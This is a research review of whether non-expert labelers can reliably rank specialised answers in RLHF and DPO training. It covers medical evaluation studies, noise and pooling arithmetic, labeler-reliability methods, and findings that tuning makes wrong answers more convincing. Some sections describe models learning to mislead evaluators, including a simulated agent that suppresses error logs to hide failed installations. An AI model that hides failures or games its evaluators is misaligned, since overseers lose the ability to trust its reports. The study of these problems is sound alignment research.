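| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy | Complete and satisfactory | Would follow the advice |
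|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

If we treat the high-accuracy answers as correct and the low-accuracy ones as wrong, the formula gives a competence of 54%. Participants tended to rate the better answers only slightly higher, so a labeler with the same approval rates would choose only a little better than chance. The doctors' answers came last on every measure in the table, though they did not differ statistically significantly from the low-accuracy AI answers.

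Clarity might explain these ratings, but length does not, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than either kind of AI answer, and the published samples include typing errors and medical shorthand. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. According to GPT-3's answer, the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The two answers disagree, and a lay reader cannot tell from the wording which is right.

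Two features of the experiment probably make the participants look worse than they were. An answer counted as "low accuracy" even if one physician approved of it and the other three said "maybe", so some participants who accepted such answers may have been right. The physicians also seem to have been biased against AI. Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to judge the answers without knowing their source, and those six found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the model's. Three of the original four, who did know the source, rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate. So the lay participants were not necessarily wrong to like the AI answers as much as the doctors'. The stronger evidence against them is that they distinguished little between the AI answers that physicians trusted and those that physicians doubted.

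Newer models make fewer crude mistakes than GPT-3. For *Faithful or Just Plausible*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from Reddit. Five physicians hardly ever flagged an invented fact, but they still saw clear differences between the models and gave ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy, completeness and advice on urgency. Ten lay participants rated all three models favourably and almost equally.

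This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups rated different qualities. The physicians scored logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while the lay participants scored how practical, understandable and trustworthy the answers were. The lay participants were not asked which model was more accurate, so their ratings can't show that they misjudged accuracy. The correlations between the two groups' ratings are more useful. For ChatGPT, lay readers found the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete harder to understand, so a labeler who chose the clearest answer would have tended to pick a less accurate one. For Gemini, lay readers put more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate. With only 30 questions, either pattern could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the qualities non-experts can perceive have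 no fixed relation to accuracy.

OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to skip items requiring expertise they lacked, but people may not notice when they lack it. Shekar and colleagues asked another group to guess whether each answer came from a doctor or an AI. The guesses were right about half the time, and people were equally confident whether they had guessed correctly or not, at around 3.9 out of 5. In the experiment with the fictional AI system, participants who saw an explanation but no links reported slightly more confidence when the reply was wrong (5.47 out of 7) than when it was right (5.26). A labeler who skips only the questions he feels unsure about will therefore keep many that he gets wrong. It would be safer for him to skip whole subjects, such as every question about drugs, because he would only need to recognise the topic.

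### Tone and layout in place of substance

Labelers who can't check the content of an answer must base their choice on something else. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied which errors affect quality ratings, using news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written mostly by language models. One group of online workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, and another group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. A refusal to do the task lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the information in the request lowered it much less.

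That could mean that readers don't much mind factual errors, but a further experiment showed that they also miss them. The researchers instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, hid these instructions from the workers, and then carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves for each kind of error. The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive texts than in cautious ones.

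The workers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Anyone who relied on the workers' marks would have wrongly concluded that caution made the texts less accurate. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in texts written with long words and technical terms, but the workers reported about as many in these as in the others, so they missed a cue that would have helped them.

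The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they admit that their marks are not strictly unbiased. They were also not experts in the subjects of the texts. None of these tasks requires a professional qualification, and the workers missed many errors that they could have found with more effort. This part of the problem would presumably be worse in medicine or law, where checking takes more effort and fails more often.

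Layout has a similar influence. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) asked 99 American readers to compare articles by professional fact-checkers with ones by language models on the same false claims about COVID-19. The readers didn't know AI was involved, and the researchers had matched the articles for length. About 62% of the judgements favoured the model's article, on clarity, completeness and persuasiveness alike. Readers mentioned its focused presentation, neutral tone and professional appearance.

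Completeness depends partly on substance, and the readers may have inferred it from structure. An automatic analysis of the larger collection found that the models' articles used less evidence than the professionals' articles. But no expert judged the pairs that the readers saw, so the models' articles may have been better. The study also shows that the appeal of a model's prose does not depend on its being longer.

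### Expertise by degrees

Physicians also miss errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School, where specialists answer questions from other doctors. They used 70 real queries, nearly all about particular patients. The three evaluators were all physicians, with only one at each level, which the article calls "beginner", "advanced" and "expert". The beginner had a year's experience in internal medicine and clinical toxicology, the advanced evaluator had four years in internal medicine, and the expert was a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years' experience.

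| | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a factual error in the chatbot's answer | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 23 of 70 (32.9%) | 39 of 70 (55.7%) |
| Found a factual error in the physicians' answer | 4 of 70 (5.7%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) | 12 of 70 (17.1%) |
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 69 of 70 (98.6%) | 68 of 70 (97.1%) | 70 of 70 (100%) |

The expert found an error in 39 of the chatbot's answers and the advanced evaluator in only 23, so the advanced evaluator must have passed at least 16 answers that the expert faulted. If the expert was right about all 39, the advanced evaluator, a qualified doctor with four years' experience who was judging questions outside his specialty, accepted at least 41% of the wrong answers (16 of 39). The same reasoning gives at least 18% for the beginner. Some of the chatbot's mistakes were gross. It described tazobactam, which doctors give together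 with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller.

The expert could also be wrong, though, and there was no answer key. The three evaluators agreed poorly on which answers contained errors, and they sometimes counted an omission as an error, which makes the figures less precise. The beginner also found more errors than the more experienced colleague. With only one person at each level, this might reflect training in toxicology, a stricter temperament or chance. The experiment shows that doctors differ in what they catch, but not how detection improves with experience.

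Their preferences, however, were almost unanimous. Even an evaluator who overlooked many errors chose the physicians' answer almost every time, although the chatbot's answers were more than twice as long (a median of 186 words against 77). Preference-based fine-tuning needs only the choice, not a list of errors, so this result would be encouraging if it held generally. But Krichevsky and colleagues report that they failed to hide the source of the answers, and the evaluators could identify the chatbot's answer in at least 69 of the 70 cases. The evaluators were also co-authors of the article, so they may have expected the chatbot to do worse. It is therefore impossible to tell how many of their 70 choices would have been the same if they had judged only the medical content.

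*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compares experts with lay people more directly, in two fields where popular advice is plentiful. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 requests in their own field. Ten lay people per field made the same comparisons, and so did GPT-4, acting as a judge. The lay people agreed with GPT-4 on which answer was better overall 80% of the time in both fields, while the dietitians agreed with it 64% of the time and the psychologists 60%.

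These figures limit how often experts and lay people could have disagreed. If lay people disagreed with GPT-4's choice in 20% of cases and dietitians in 36%, the two groups must have made opposite choices in between 16% and 56% of cases. For mental health, the range is 20% to 60%. Both ranges are wide, but neither includes zero, so the groups were not interchangeable.

The explanations that experts and GPT-4 gave for their choices help show why they disagreed. Experts objected to outdated nutritional claims and to answers that offered a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, while GPT-4 often overlooked these faults. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas experts often wanted something short that a worried patient could take in. Psychologists in particular thought that too much information could confuse or harm a client. So not every disagreement was about facts.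 An expert may reject an accurate answer because it would be bad for the person reading it, and a lay person who likes that answer has not made a factual mistake. Clinicians' preferences are also an imperfect guide to accuracy.

### Where non-experts can do as well

Non-experts are sometimes good enough. Snow and colleagues (2008) found that a few non-experts matched an expert on simple language tasks when their labels were pooled. Pooling suits such tasks because anyone who speaks the language can judge, for example, whether a headline is sad. All the evidence is in the words, only a few labels are possible, and an expert can add little beyond care and practice. Mistakes come mostly from haste or misreading, so they are largely random and average out.

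A drug interaction has almost none of these features. The decisive evidence is a fact about an enzyme, which may not appear in either answer. Ten people who have never heard of the enzyme know no more about it than one does. Pooling their judgments can even reduce accuracy if most of them lean towards the same wrong answer.

However, most specialised answers also contain things that anyone can judge. In their experiments with summaries and how-to guides, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included a text written for a different request, and the workers correctly rated it lower more than 97% of the time. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the workers' agreement was 0.94 on whether a text was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it contained factual errors. A non-expert can therefore judge well whether an answer about simvastatin addresses the question at all.

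This ability has a drawback, because noticing that a text did not fit the request also affected the workers' judgment of facts they had not checked. They reported more factual errors in the misplaced texts, although they had been instructed to judge facts without regard to the request. Visible merits probably work the same way, making a well-organised answer seem more accurate, though the experiment did not test this.

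Non-experts will also choose correctly when the better answer is the one they find more appealing. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026) showed 224 people in Germany two replies to a question from a health forum, one by a physiotherapist and one by GPT-4. Most preferred GPT-4's reply on nearly every measure of empathy and clarity. Three practising physiotherapists also rated it higher, for both clinical accuracy and completeness. People with a degree in a health field were no more or less likely than others to favour it. In this case, a labeler with no knowledge of physiotherapy who chose the more thorough reply would have agreed with the physiotherapists.

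However, this was only one case, and an easy one. The physiotherapist had written about 55 words of general advice, and GPT-4 had written about 290, with exercises under numbered headings. Everyone also saw the physiotherapist's reply first. Like everyone else, the specialists may have been responding to the length and structure of GPT-4's answer.

Labelers' comparisons for preference-based fine-tuning are usually harder, because both answers tend to come from the same model or similar ones, so they share a tone and layout and differ in a detail. The replies in the experiment with the fictional AI system resembled such pairs, since Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had ChatGPT write justifications for both the correct and the wrong answer to every question. In three of the twelve wrong replies, the justification happened to contradict the answer. In one of them, ChatGPT claimed that more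 than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half.

Participants accepted the wrong answer in 70% of cases where the explanation contradicted it, compared with 83% where the explanation was consistent with it. Some noticed the contradiction and later said it was why they had disagreed, but most either missed it or accepted the answer anyway. Checking the arithmetic required no specialist knowledge, so an expert in a hurry might have missed the contradiction too.

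## When labeling errors cancel out and when they are learned

A labeler who overlooks a wrong dose adds one mistaken label to a dataset of tens of thousands. Whether that mistake matters depends largely on whether most non-experts err in the same direction, which is the argument's second premise. Simple arithmetic shows how differently random and shared errors affect the model.

### Accidental errors

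Suppose that labelers who knew the truth would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that accidents, such as a slip of the mouse, reverse a share ε of all labels. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways. Either the labeler preferred A and the label stayed as it was, with probability p(1 − ε), or he preferred B and the label flipped, with probability (1 − p)ε. Adding the two gives

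observed preference for A = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If p is 88% and ε is 20%, the observed preference for A is 73%, so A still leads, though by less. The same holds for any ε below one half. At one half, the observed preference is 50% for every pair, so the labels carry no information. Above one half, the order of the two answers reverses.

Moderate random error preserves the order of the answers but shrinks the lead of the preferred one. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 88% corresponds to a lead of two points of reward. With ε at 20%, the observed preference falls to 73% and the lead to one point. With ε at 40%, they fall to 58% and 0.3 points. Smaller leads make the tuning weaker. For a hypothetical reference model that gives the correct and the wrong answer equally often, with β at 0.5, clean labels raise accuracy from 50% to 98%. Accuracy rises only to 88% if 20% of the labels are flipped,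 and to 65% if 40% are. Given enough data, random error of this kind reduces the gain from tuning but does not make the model less accurate than it was before.

Cancelling out flipped labels can take a lot of data. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analysed a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate, ε. It needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. That is about three times as many when ε is 20%, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%. The factor is squared because flips multiply the lead in vote share by 1 − 2ε, while chance fluctuations in that share shrink only with the square root of the number of labels.

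The same researchers tested the theory on a small model, GPT-2 large, which they trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the labels, so they knew the true preference for each of the 10,000 training pairs. They flipped each label with a probability of 40%. Reviews from the model tuned on clean labels scored an average of 0.99 on the classifier. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version scored 0.99. At this flip rate, the correction triples the loss for the recorded label and subtracts twice the loss for the reverse label, which cancels the effect of the flips on average. It works only if the developer can estimate the flip rate, ε, and if ε is the same for every pair.

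Reward models are also fairly robust to random labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced growing shares of the training labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, where a reward model picks the better of two answers. The score was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half, and 72.2% with three-quarters. It fell to 53.2%, close to chance, when every label was random. Scores fell more on difficult conversations and reasoning, which are probably closer to specialised questions than casual chat is.

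Random error can still do harm in practice, despite the robustness seen in such tests. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which ten extra percentage points of noise cut a tuned model's win rate by tens of points. Developers also have a limited number of labels, and only a few of them may come from a specialised field.

### Why pooling can make things worse

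A developer can also reduce random error by asking several people about each pair and taking the majority answer. If eleven labelers each choose correctly 60% of the time, independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 labelers, it will be right about 98% of the time. But if each labeler is right 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 25% of the time with eleven labelers and about 2% of the time with 101.

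Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labeled by only one person, but fitting one set of reward model parameters to many similar pairs has an effect similar to pooling labels. If labelers tend to choose correctly on questions about drug interactions, the reward model can learn to prefer correct answers even when individual labels are unreliable, but it can learn to prefer incorrect answers just as well if labelers tend to choose those.

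The labelers who are right 40% of the time are also independent, in that none of them copies another and some choose correctly by chance on each question. Averaging their judgements still doesn't remove the error if the typical labeler leans the wrong way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this distinction between independent errors and a shared lean while discussing another possible cause of shared error, the strain of stressful annotation work. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, not evidence that strain has biased any dataset, but the statistical point applies equally to errors caused by ignorance.

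Correlation between labelers adds a separate problem, because it reduces the number of independent opinions. A standard approximation for n labelers whose errors have correlation ρ is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.2, eleven labelers provide about as much information as 3.7 independent ones, and a thousand provide only about as much as five. A thousand people who all consult the same misleading web page may know little more than a handful of them would.

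Labelers' average accuracy can hide questions on which their errors don't cancel out. Suppose that labelers are right 90% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 60%, and a calculation that uses only this average predicts that a majority vote of eleven labelers will be right 75% of the time. But the majority is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so its overall accuracy is still about 60%. Labelers mostly agree with each other in both groups, so a developer who looks for disagreement will not find the questions they tend to get wrong.

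Real preference data is probably uneven in this way. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) observes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement than simple ones. It also estimates that between 1.4% and 47.8% of labels are noisy in several public datasets, including 39% in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Kim and colleagues used to measure forgetting. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compares the labels in HH-RLHF with the preferences of eight highly rated reward models. For 26% of the comparisons, at most three of the models agreed with the label.

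Neither figure shows how labelers did on specialised questions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons, 900 concern everyday matters and have an error rate of 5%, while 100 concern drugs and have an error rate of 70%. The overall rate is 11.5%, which would be easy to overcome if it were the same for every comparison. But collecting more labels of the same kind would give the right answer on the 900 everyday comparisons and the wrong answer on most of the 100 drug comparisons.

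Some of the errors Yeh and colleagues found look random. Three people re-examined a sample of the comparisons and explained their judgements. When no reward model agreed with the original label and at least two of the three people also rejected it, the label was a plain mistake in 64% of cases. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original labeler preferred the reply that suggested board games again. Careful reading would have prevented that mistake, and most labelers have no reason to repeat it. However, HH-RLHF is mostly everyday conversation, so this finding is little help in understanding errors that come from not knowing pharmacology.

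### A shared taste for polish

Experiments on how people judge answers do suggest shared leanings, since workers missed more factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones, and readers tended to favour a professional appearance. To see what such a leaning could do to a model, suppose that labelers' choices imply the reward

reward = a × correct + b × polish

where "correct" and "polish" are each either 1 or 0. The number a measures how much the labelers value correctness, and b how much they value polish. Let b be 1, let a be 0.5 for non-experts and 2 for experts, and let β be 0.5. (All of these figures are invented.)

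According to the Bradley–Terry formula, these non-experts do better than chance when two answers are equally polished, choosing the correct one 62% of the time. But when the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is polished, they choose correctly only 38% of the time, because polish influences them more than correctness does. Experts like polish just as much but still choose the plain correct answer 73% of the time.

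Suppose a reference model gives a plain correct answer 70% of the time and a polished wrong one 30% of the time. The ideal solution multiplies each share by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With non-expert labels, the plain correct answer gets 0.7 × e¹ = 1.90 and the polished wrong one gets 0.3 × e² = 2.22. The model's true accuracy is therefore 1.90 / 4.12, or about 46%, down from 70%. With expert labels, the correct answer gets 0.7 × e⁴ = 38.2, and accuracy rises to about 95%.

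In that example, the model has no answers that are both correct and appealing to labelers. Suppose instead that 60% of its initial answers are plain and correct, 10% are polished and correct, and 30% are polished and wrong. Initial accuracy is again 70%. With non-expert labels and β at 0.5, accuracy falls only to 62%. If the developer optimises harder by lowering β to 0.2, accuracy rises to 81%. The table also includes labelers who give no weight to correctness.

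| True accuracy after tuning | No polished correct answers | 10% polished correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70% | 70% |
| Experts (a = 2), β = 0.5 | 95% | 97% |
| Non-experts (a = 0.5), β = 0.5 | 46% | 62% |
| Non-experts (a = 0.5), β = 0.2 | 16% | 81% |
| No weight on correctness (a = 0), β = 0.5 | 24% | 38% |
| No weight on correctness (a = 0), β = 0.2 | 2% | 26% |

Optimising harder does great harm when polished correct answers are missing, but it helps when they are available, provided that labelers value correctness at least a little. Polished correct answers start out rare but have the highest reward, 1.5 against 1 for polished wrong ones. An answer becomes more common as long as its reward exceeds the average reward of the model's answers, which starts at 0.75. Gentle tuning therefore replaces plain correct answers with polished answers, both correct and wrong, and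 accuracy falls because some of the replacements are wrong. Stronger tuning makes polished correct answers so common that the average rises above 1, and polished wrong answers then become less common too. As the developer lowers β, accuracy in this example falls to a minimum of 62% at a β of about 0.56, returns to 70% at about 0.28, and then keeps rising.

Accuracy recovers in this way only if a is positive. If labelers are indifferent to correctness, strong tuning selects for polish alone, and accuracy approaches 25%, the share of correct answers among the polished ones. If a is negative, as it might be for a popular misconception, accuracy approaches zero. If a is positive but small, recovery requires very strong tuning. Lay readers' approval of medical answers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment implied a competence of about 54%, which corresponds to an a of only 0.16 if the answers were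 equally polished. With that value, the model in the right-hand column would regain its original accuracy only once β had fallen to about 0.08. Such strong tuning could expose other flaws in the reward model before accuracy recovered.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general rule behind these figures in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They studied a model's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, but their theorem covers any undesirable kind of answer, including wrong ones. Tuning makes wrong answers to a question more common exactly when the average of exp(reward / β) is larger over the reference model's wrong answers than over its correct ones. In the model with some polished correct answers and non-expert labels, the averages are 7.4 for wrong answers and 5.2 for correct ones when β is 0.5, so accuracy falls. When β is 0.2, they are 148 and 269, so accuracy rises.

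Shapira and colleagues show that the size of the change is also proportional to the reference model's share of wrong answers multiplied by its share of correct ones. This product is tiny when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. If the first model had started with 99% plain correct answers and 1% polished wrong ones, non-expert labels with β at 0.5 would have lowered its accuracy only to 97%. A shared preference for polish therefore lowers accuracy most on questions where the model's answers are already split between right and wrong, which may well be the harder specialised questions.

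The theory treats the reward as given, but a real reward model can reward polish more than the labelers do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on answers that isolated surface features, and found that the models' choices conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper traces the problem to training data in which such features are unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected answers. In the example, this means that b can be larger for the reward model than for the labelers.

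### Labelers who see only part of the evidence

The worked example assumes that labelers like polish for its own sake, but they may instead care only about the truth and use polish as a clue to it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a similar case, in which an evaluator cares about what an AI system really did but sees only part of it. He forms a belief about the rest from what he sees, then chooses between two outcomes by their expected value under that belief, with the random variation of the Bradley–Terry model. The training procedure treats his choices as though he had seen everything.

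With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always produce the same observations, the procedure learns how good each outcome looks to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues compare a system that maximises this apparent value with one that maximises true value. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, the first system must show at least one of two faults, neither of which requires intent. In "deceptive inflation", the evaluator overestimates the first system more than the second, and it looks better to him as a result. In "overjustification", he underestimates the first system less than the second, but its true value is lower, as when it wastes effort on proving that it did good work.

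The system trained on apparent value has a higher apparent value than the truly best system but a lower true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the system trained on apparent value must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

Suppose a non-expert labeler gives the correct simvastatin answer a 40% chance of being right and the wrong one a 70% chance. To him, a model that always gave the correct answer would look 40% accurate, while one that always gave the wrong answer would look 70% accurate, so training on his judgments would favour the wrong answer. This can happen even if he wants the truth as much as a pharmacist does, because he can't tell which answer is correct.

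Lang and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only its log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the agent may have skipped it or hidden a failed installation. If the evaluator rarely suspects hiding, the agent learns to hide its failures. In simulations, once the evaluator was suspicious enough, the agent switched to an ordinary installation with visible errors, exactly where the theory predicted. By analogy, labelers who know that a model's confident answers about drugs are often wrong should give less credit to confidence. In the extreme and unrealistic case of an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the system behaves, apparent and true value are equal on average.

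The theorem compares the trained system with the best possible one, not with the same system before training, so training on appearances could improve a model greatly and still satisfy the theorem. The analysis also omits the penalty for moving away from a reference model, although the strength of that penalty, β, made a large difference in the worked example. The "value" in the theorem may include more than correctness, so an overjustified answer could lose value for being tediously long and still be accurate.

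The paper models an evaluator who lacks evidence rather than expertise. A non-expert can read every word of the simvastatin answer but lacks the knowledge to tell whether it is true. The mathematics can cover this case, because the evaluator's belief can be any probability distribution, however ill-informed. But it assumes a single evaluator with fixed values and doesn't show that real labelers share mistaken beliefs.

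A second theorem in the paper implies that developers who knew such beliefs exactly could correct for them in some cases. In four simulated tests, a procedure that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The standard procedure found it in none. In other cases, the evaluator's choices do not contain enough information. If two different outcomes look identical to him, developers can infer from his choices only their average value as he sees it, and many assignments of value to the two fit his choices equally well. So if a layman cannot distinguish a safe waiting period between two drugs from an unsafe one, no number of his comparisons will identify the safe one.

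### Judging labelers by their agreement

If some labelers are better than others, a developer might give more weight to the good ones, but it is difficult to identify them without an answer key. One family of methods, dating back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates the correct labels and the labelers' reliability together, using each to improve the other. Cao and colleagues' RE-PO method applies this idea to preference tuning. It assumes that every pair of responses has a true preference and that each labeler reports it correctly with a fixed probability η, which represents that labeler's reliability.

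The procedure uses expectation–maximisation, a general technique for estimating quantities that depend on something unobserved. In RE-PO, the unobserved fact is whether each label is correct. It works as follows:

1. Give every labeler the same initial reliability. Cao and colleagues used 90% in their main experiments.
2. For each label, take the probability p that the current model assigns to the recorded preference, and calculate the probability w that the label is correct: w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
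3. Train the model on each pair with weight w on the recorded label and weight 1 − w on its reverse.
4. Set each labeler's reliability to the average w of his labels, and return to the second step.

If the model has no opinion on a pair (p = 50%), a label from someone with 90% reliability has a 90% chance of being correct. If the model has learned from similar pairs to give the recorded preference a probability of only 5%, w falls to 32%, and training pushes mostly against the label. If the labeler's reliability is only 60%, a model probability of 20% is enough to lower w to 27%. A careless labeler therefore gradually loses influence, because his random choices conflict with patterns the model has learned from everyone else.

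RE-PO works well when labeling errors are of the kind it assumes. Cao and colleagues took GPT-4o's preferences as the truth, added controlled amounts of synthetic noise for one or two simulated labelers, and found that the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. They then tuned Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human labelers, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference system. The length-adjusted win rate was 36.7% with ordinary DPO and 41.1% with RE-PO. A higher win rate means that the judge rated the answers more favorably, not necessarily that more of them were correct.

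The method fails when labelers share an error, because we cannot tell from the labels alone which side is right. The probability of seeing a given label is pη + (1 − p)(1 − η), which stays the same if we replace p with 1 − p and η with 1 − η. The same labels are therefore equally likely whether most labelers are right and a few are wrong, or most are wrong and a few are right. The method has to choose between these two cases using its starting assumptions. Starting every labeler at 90% reliability amounts to assuming that the majority is right.

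Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true reliabilities from almost any starting point, but only for a model whose probabilities already match the true preferences. For a drug question, this condition assumes that the model already has the missing expert knowledge. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat incorrect labels as reliable.

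In the DPO version of RE-PO, the model's own knowledge of pharmacology cannot expose the labelers' mistakes at the start of training. This is because p depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model, and it has not yet moved, so every pair begins at 50%. The knowledge might help later, if the model learns a consistent pattern of true answers more easily than a mixture of errors. But if most labelers prefer polished answers, polish is also a consistent pattern, and probably an easier one to learn.

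Methods that compare several labels for the same pair of answers have the same weakness. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how often each labeler prefers the first answer, prefers the second, or reports a tie, depending on which of these verdicts is true. This can capture habits such as avoiding a firm choice. But they also estimate the "true" verdict from the labels, and they say it isn't meant to be a single objectively correct answer.

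Suppose nine laymen and two pharmacists label the same pairs, without ties, and the method starts by assuming that each is 80% reliable. On the simvastatin question, the laymen all choose the long wrong answer and the pharmacists choose the short correct one. Each vote multiplies the odds by four, so a lead of seven votes gives odds of 4⁷, or about 16,000 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer. The method therefore counts the pharmacists' choice as an error. If a fifth of all pairs are like this one and everyone agrees on the rest, the method ends up rating the pharmacists about 80% reliable and the laymen nearly 100%.

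Huang and colleagues' method also gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable labelers agree. With the scaling that worked best overall in their tests, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and one that splits equally reliable labelers three to two gets 0.51. This weighting reduces the influence of ambiguous pairs and improved win rates in most of their comparisons. But a mistake that every labeler makes also gets a weight of 0.88, more than a correct label that only a narrow majority supports.

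To break the symmetry, the developer would need evidence from outside the labels, such as drug comparisons whose answers pharmacists have checked. The developer would also have to estimate the labelers' reliability separately for each field. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, labelers who got 70% of the drug questions wrong were still right 88.5% of the time overall, so a single score would make them look like good judges of drug interactions.

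## Whether training on fallible judgements makes answers more convincing than correct

Errors that labelers share harm a model only if training makes wrong answers more frequent or harder to spot. The argument's third premise is that it does. Testing this requires measuring how often the same model's answers are correct, and how often people accept them as correct, before and after tuning. If only acceptance rises, training has made the answers more convincing but not more correct.

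Wen and colleagues took both measurements with paid participants and presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Another group later examined the code and found that the model was trained without most of the information it needed to answer correctly, though other researchers often cite the result as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

### Readers and programmers against the clock

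Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. The first was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and several people working without a time limit had established the right answer. The researchers cut the four options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task was programming, with problems from the APPS benchmark. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

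The researchers used two small models, Llama-2-7B for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. After supervised fine-tuning on examples, they applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards. On the reading task, a "task-specific" reward model imitated people's judgements of arguments about such questions. In a separate run, a "general" reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two models and vote for the better answer.

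There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so a program instead earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule was meant to imitate people in a pilot study, who had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests each. It correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and better than the full set of tests did (0.49).

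To measure how convincing the answers were, the researchers recruited 35 readers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. None of them supplied labels for the training. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after tuning.

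| Task and reward | Change in approval | Participants' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but people accepted wrong answers more often after reinforcement learning. This increase can't come from a shift towards trickier questions, because the false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning.

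The error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Because about half of the model's reading answers were correct, a labeler's competence at choosing between a right and a wrong answer, as defined earlier, is 100% minus his error rate. The readers' competence therefore fell from 57% to about 42% with the task-specific reward, and from 59% to 52% with the general one. If a developer had hired the same people to label the next round of training, their choices would have favoured wrong answers in the first case and been little better than chance in the second.

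Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the additional errors. Readers used their full three minutes on both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of the participants made more errors when judging the tuned model, so the averages don't come from a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with ten participants and a p-value of 0.049.

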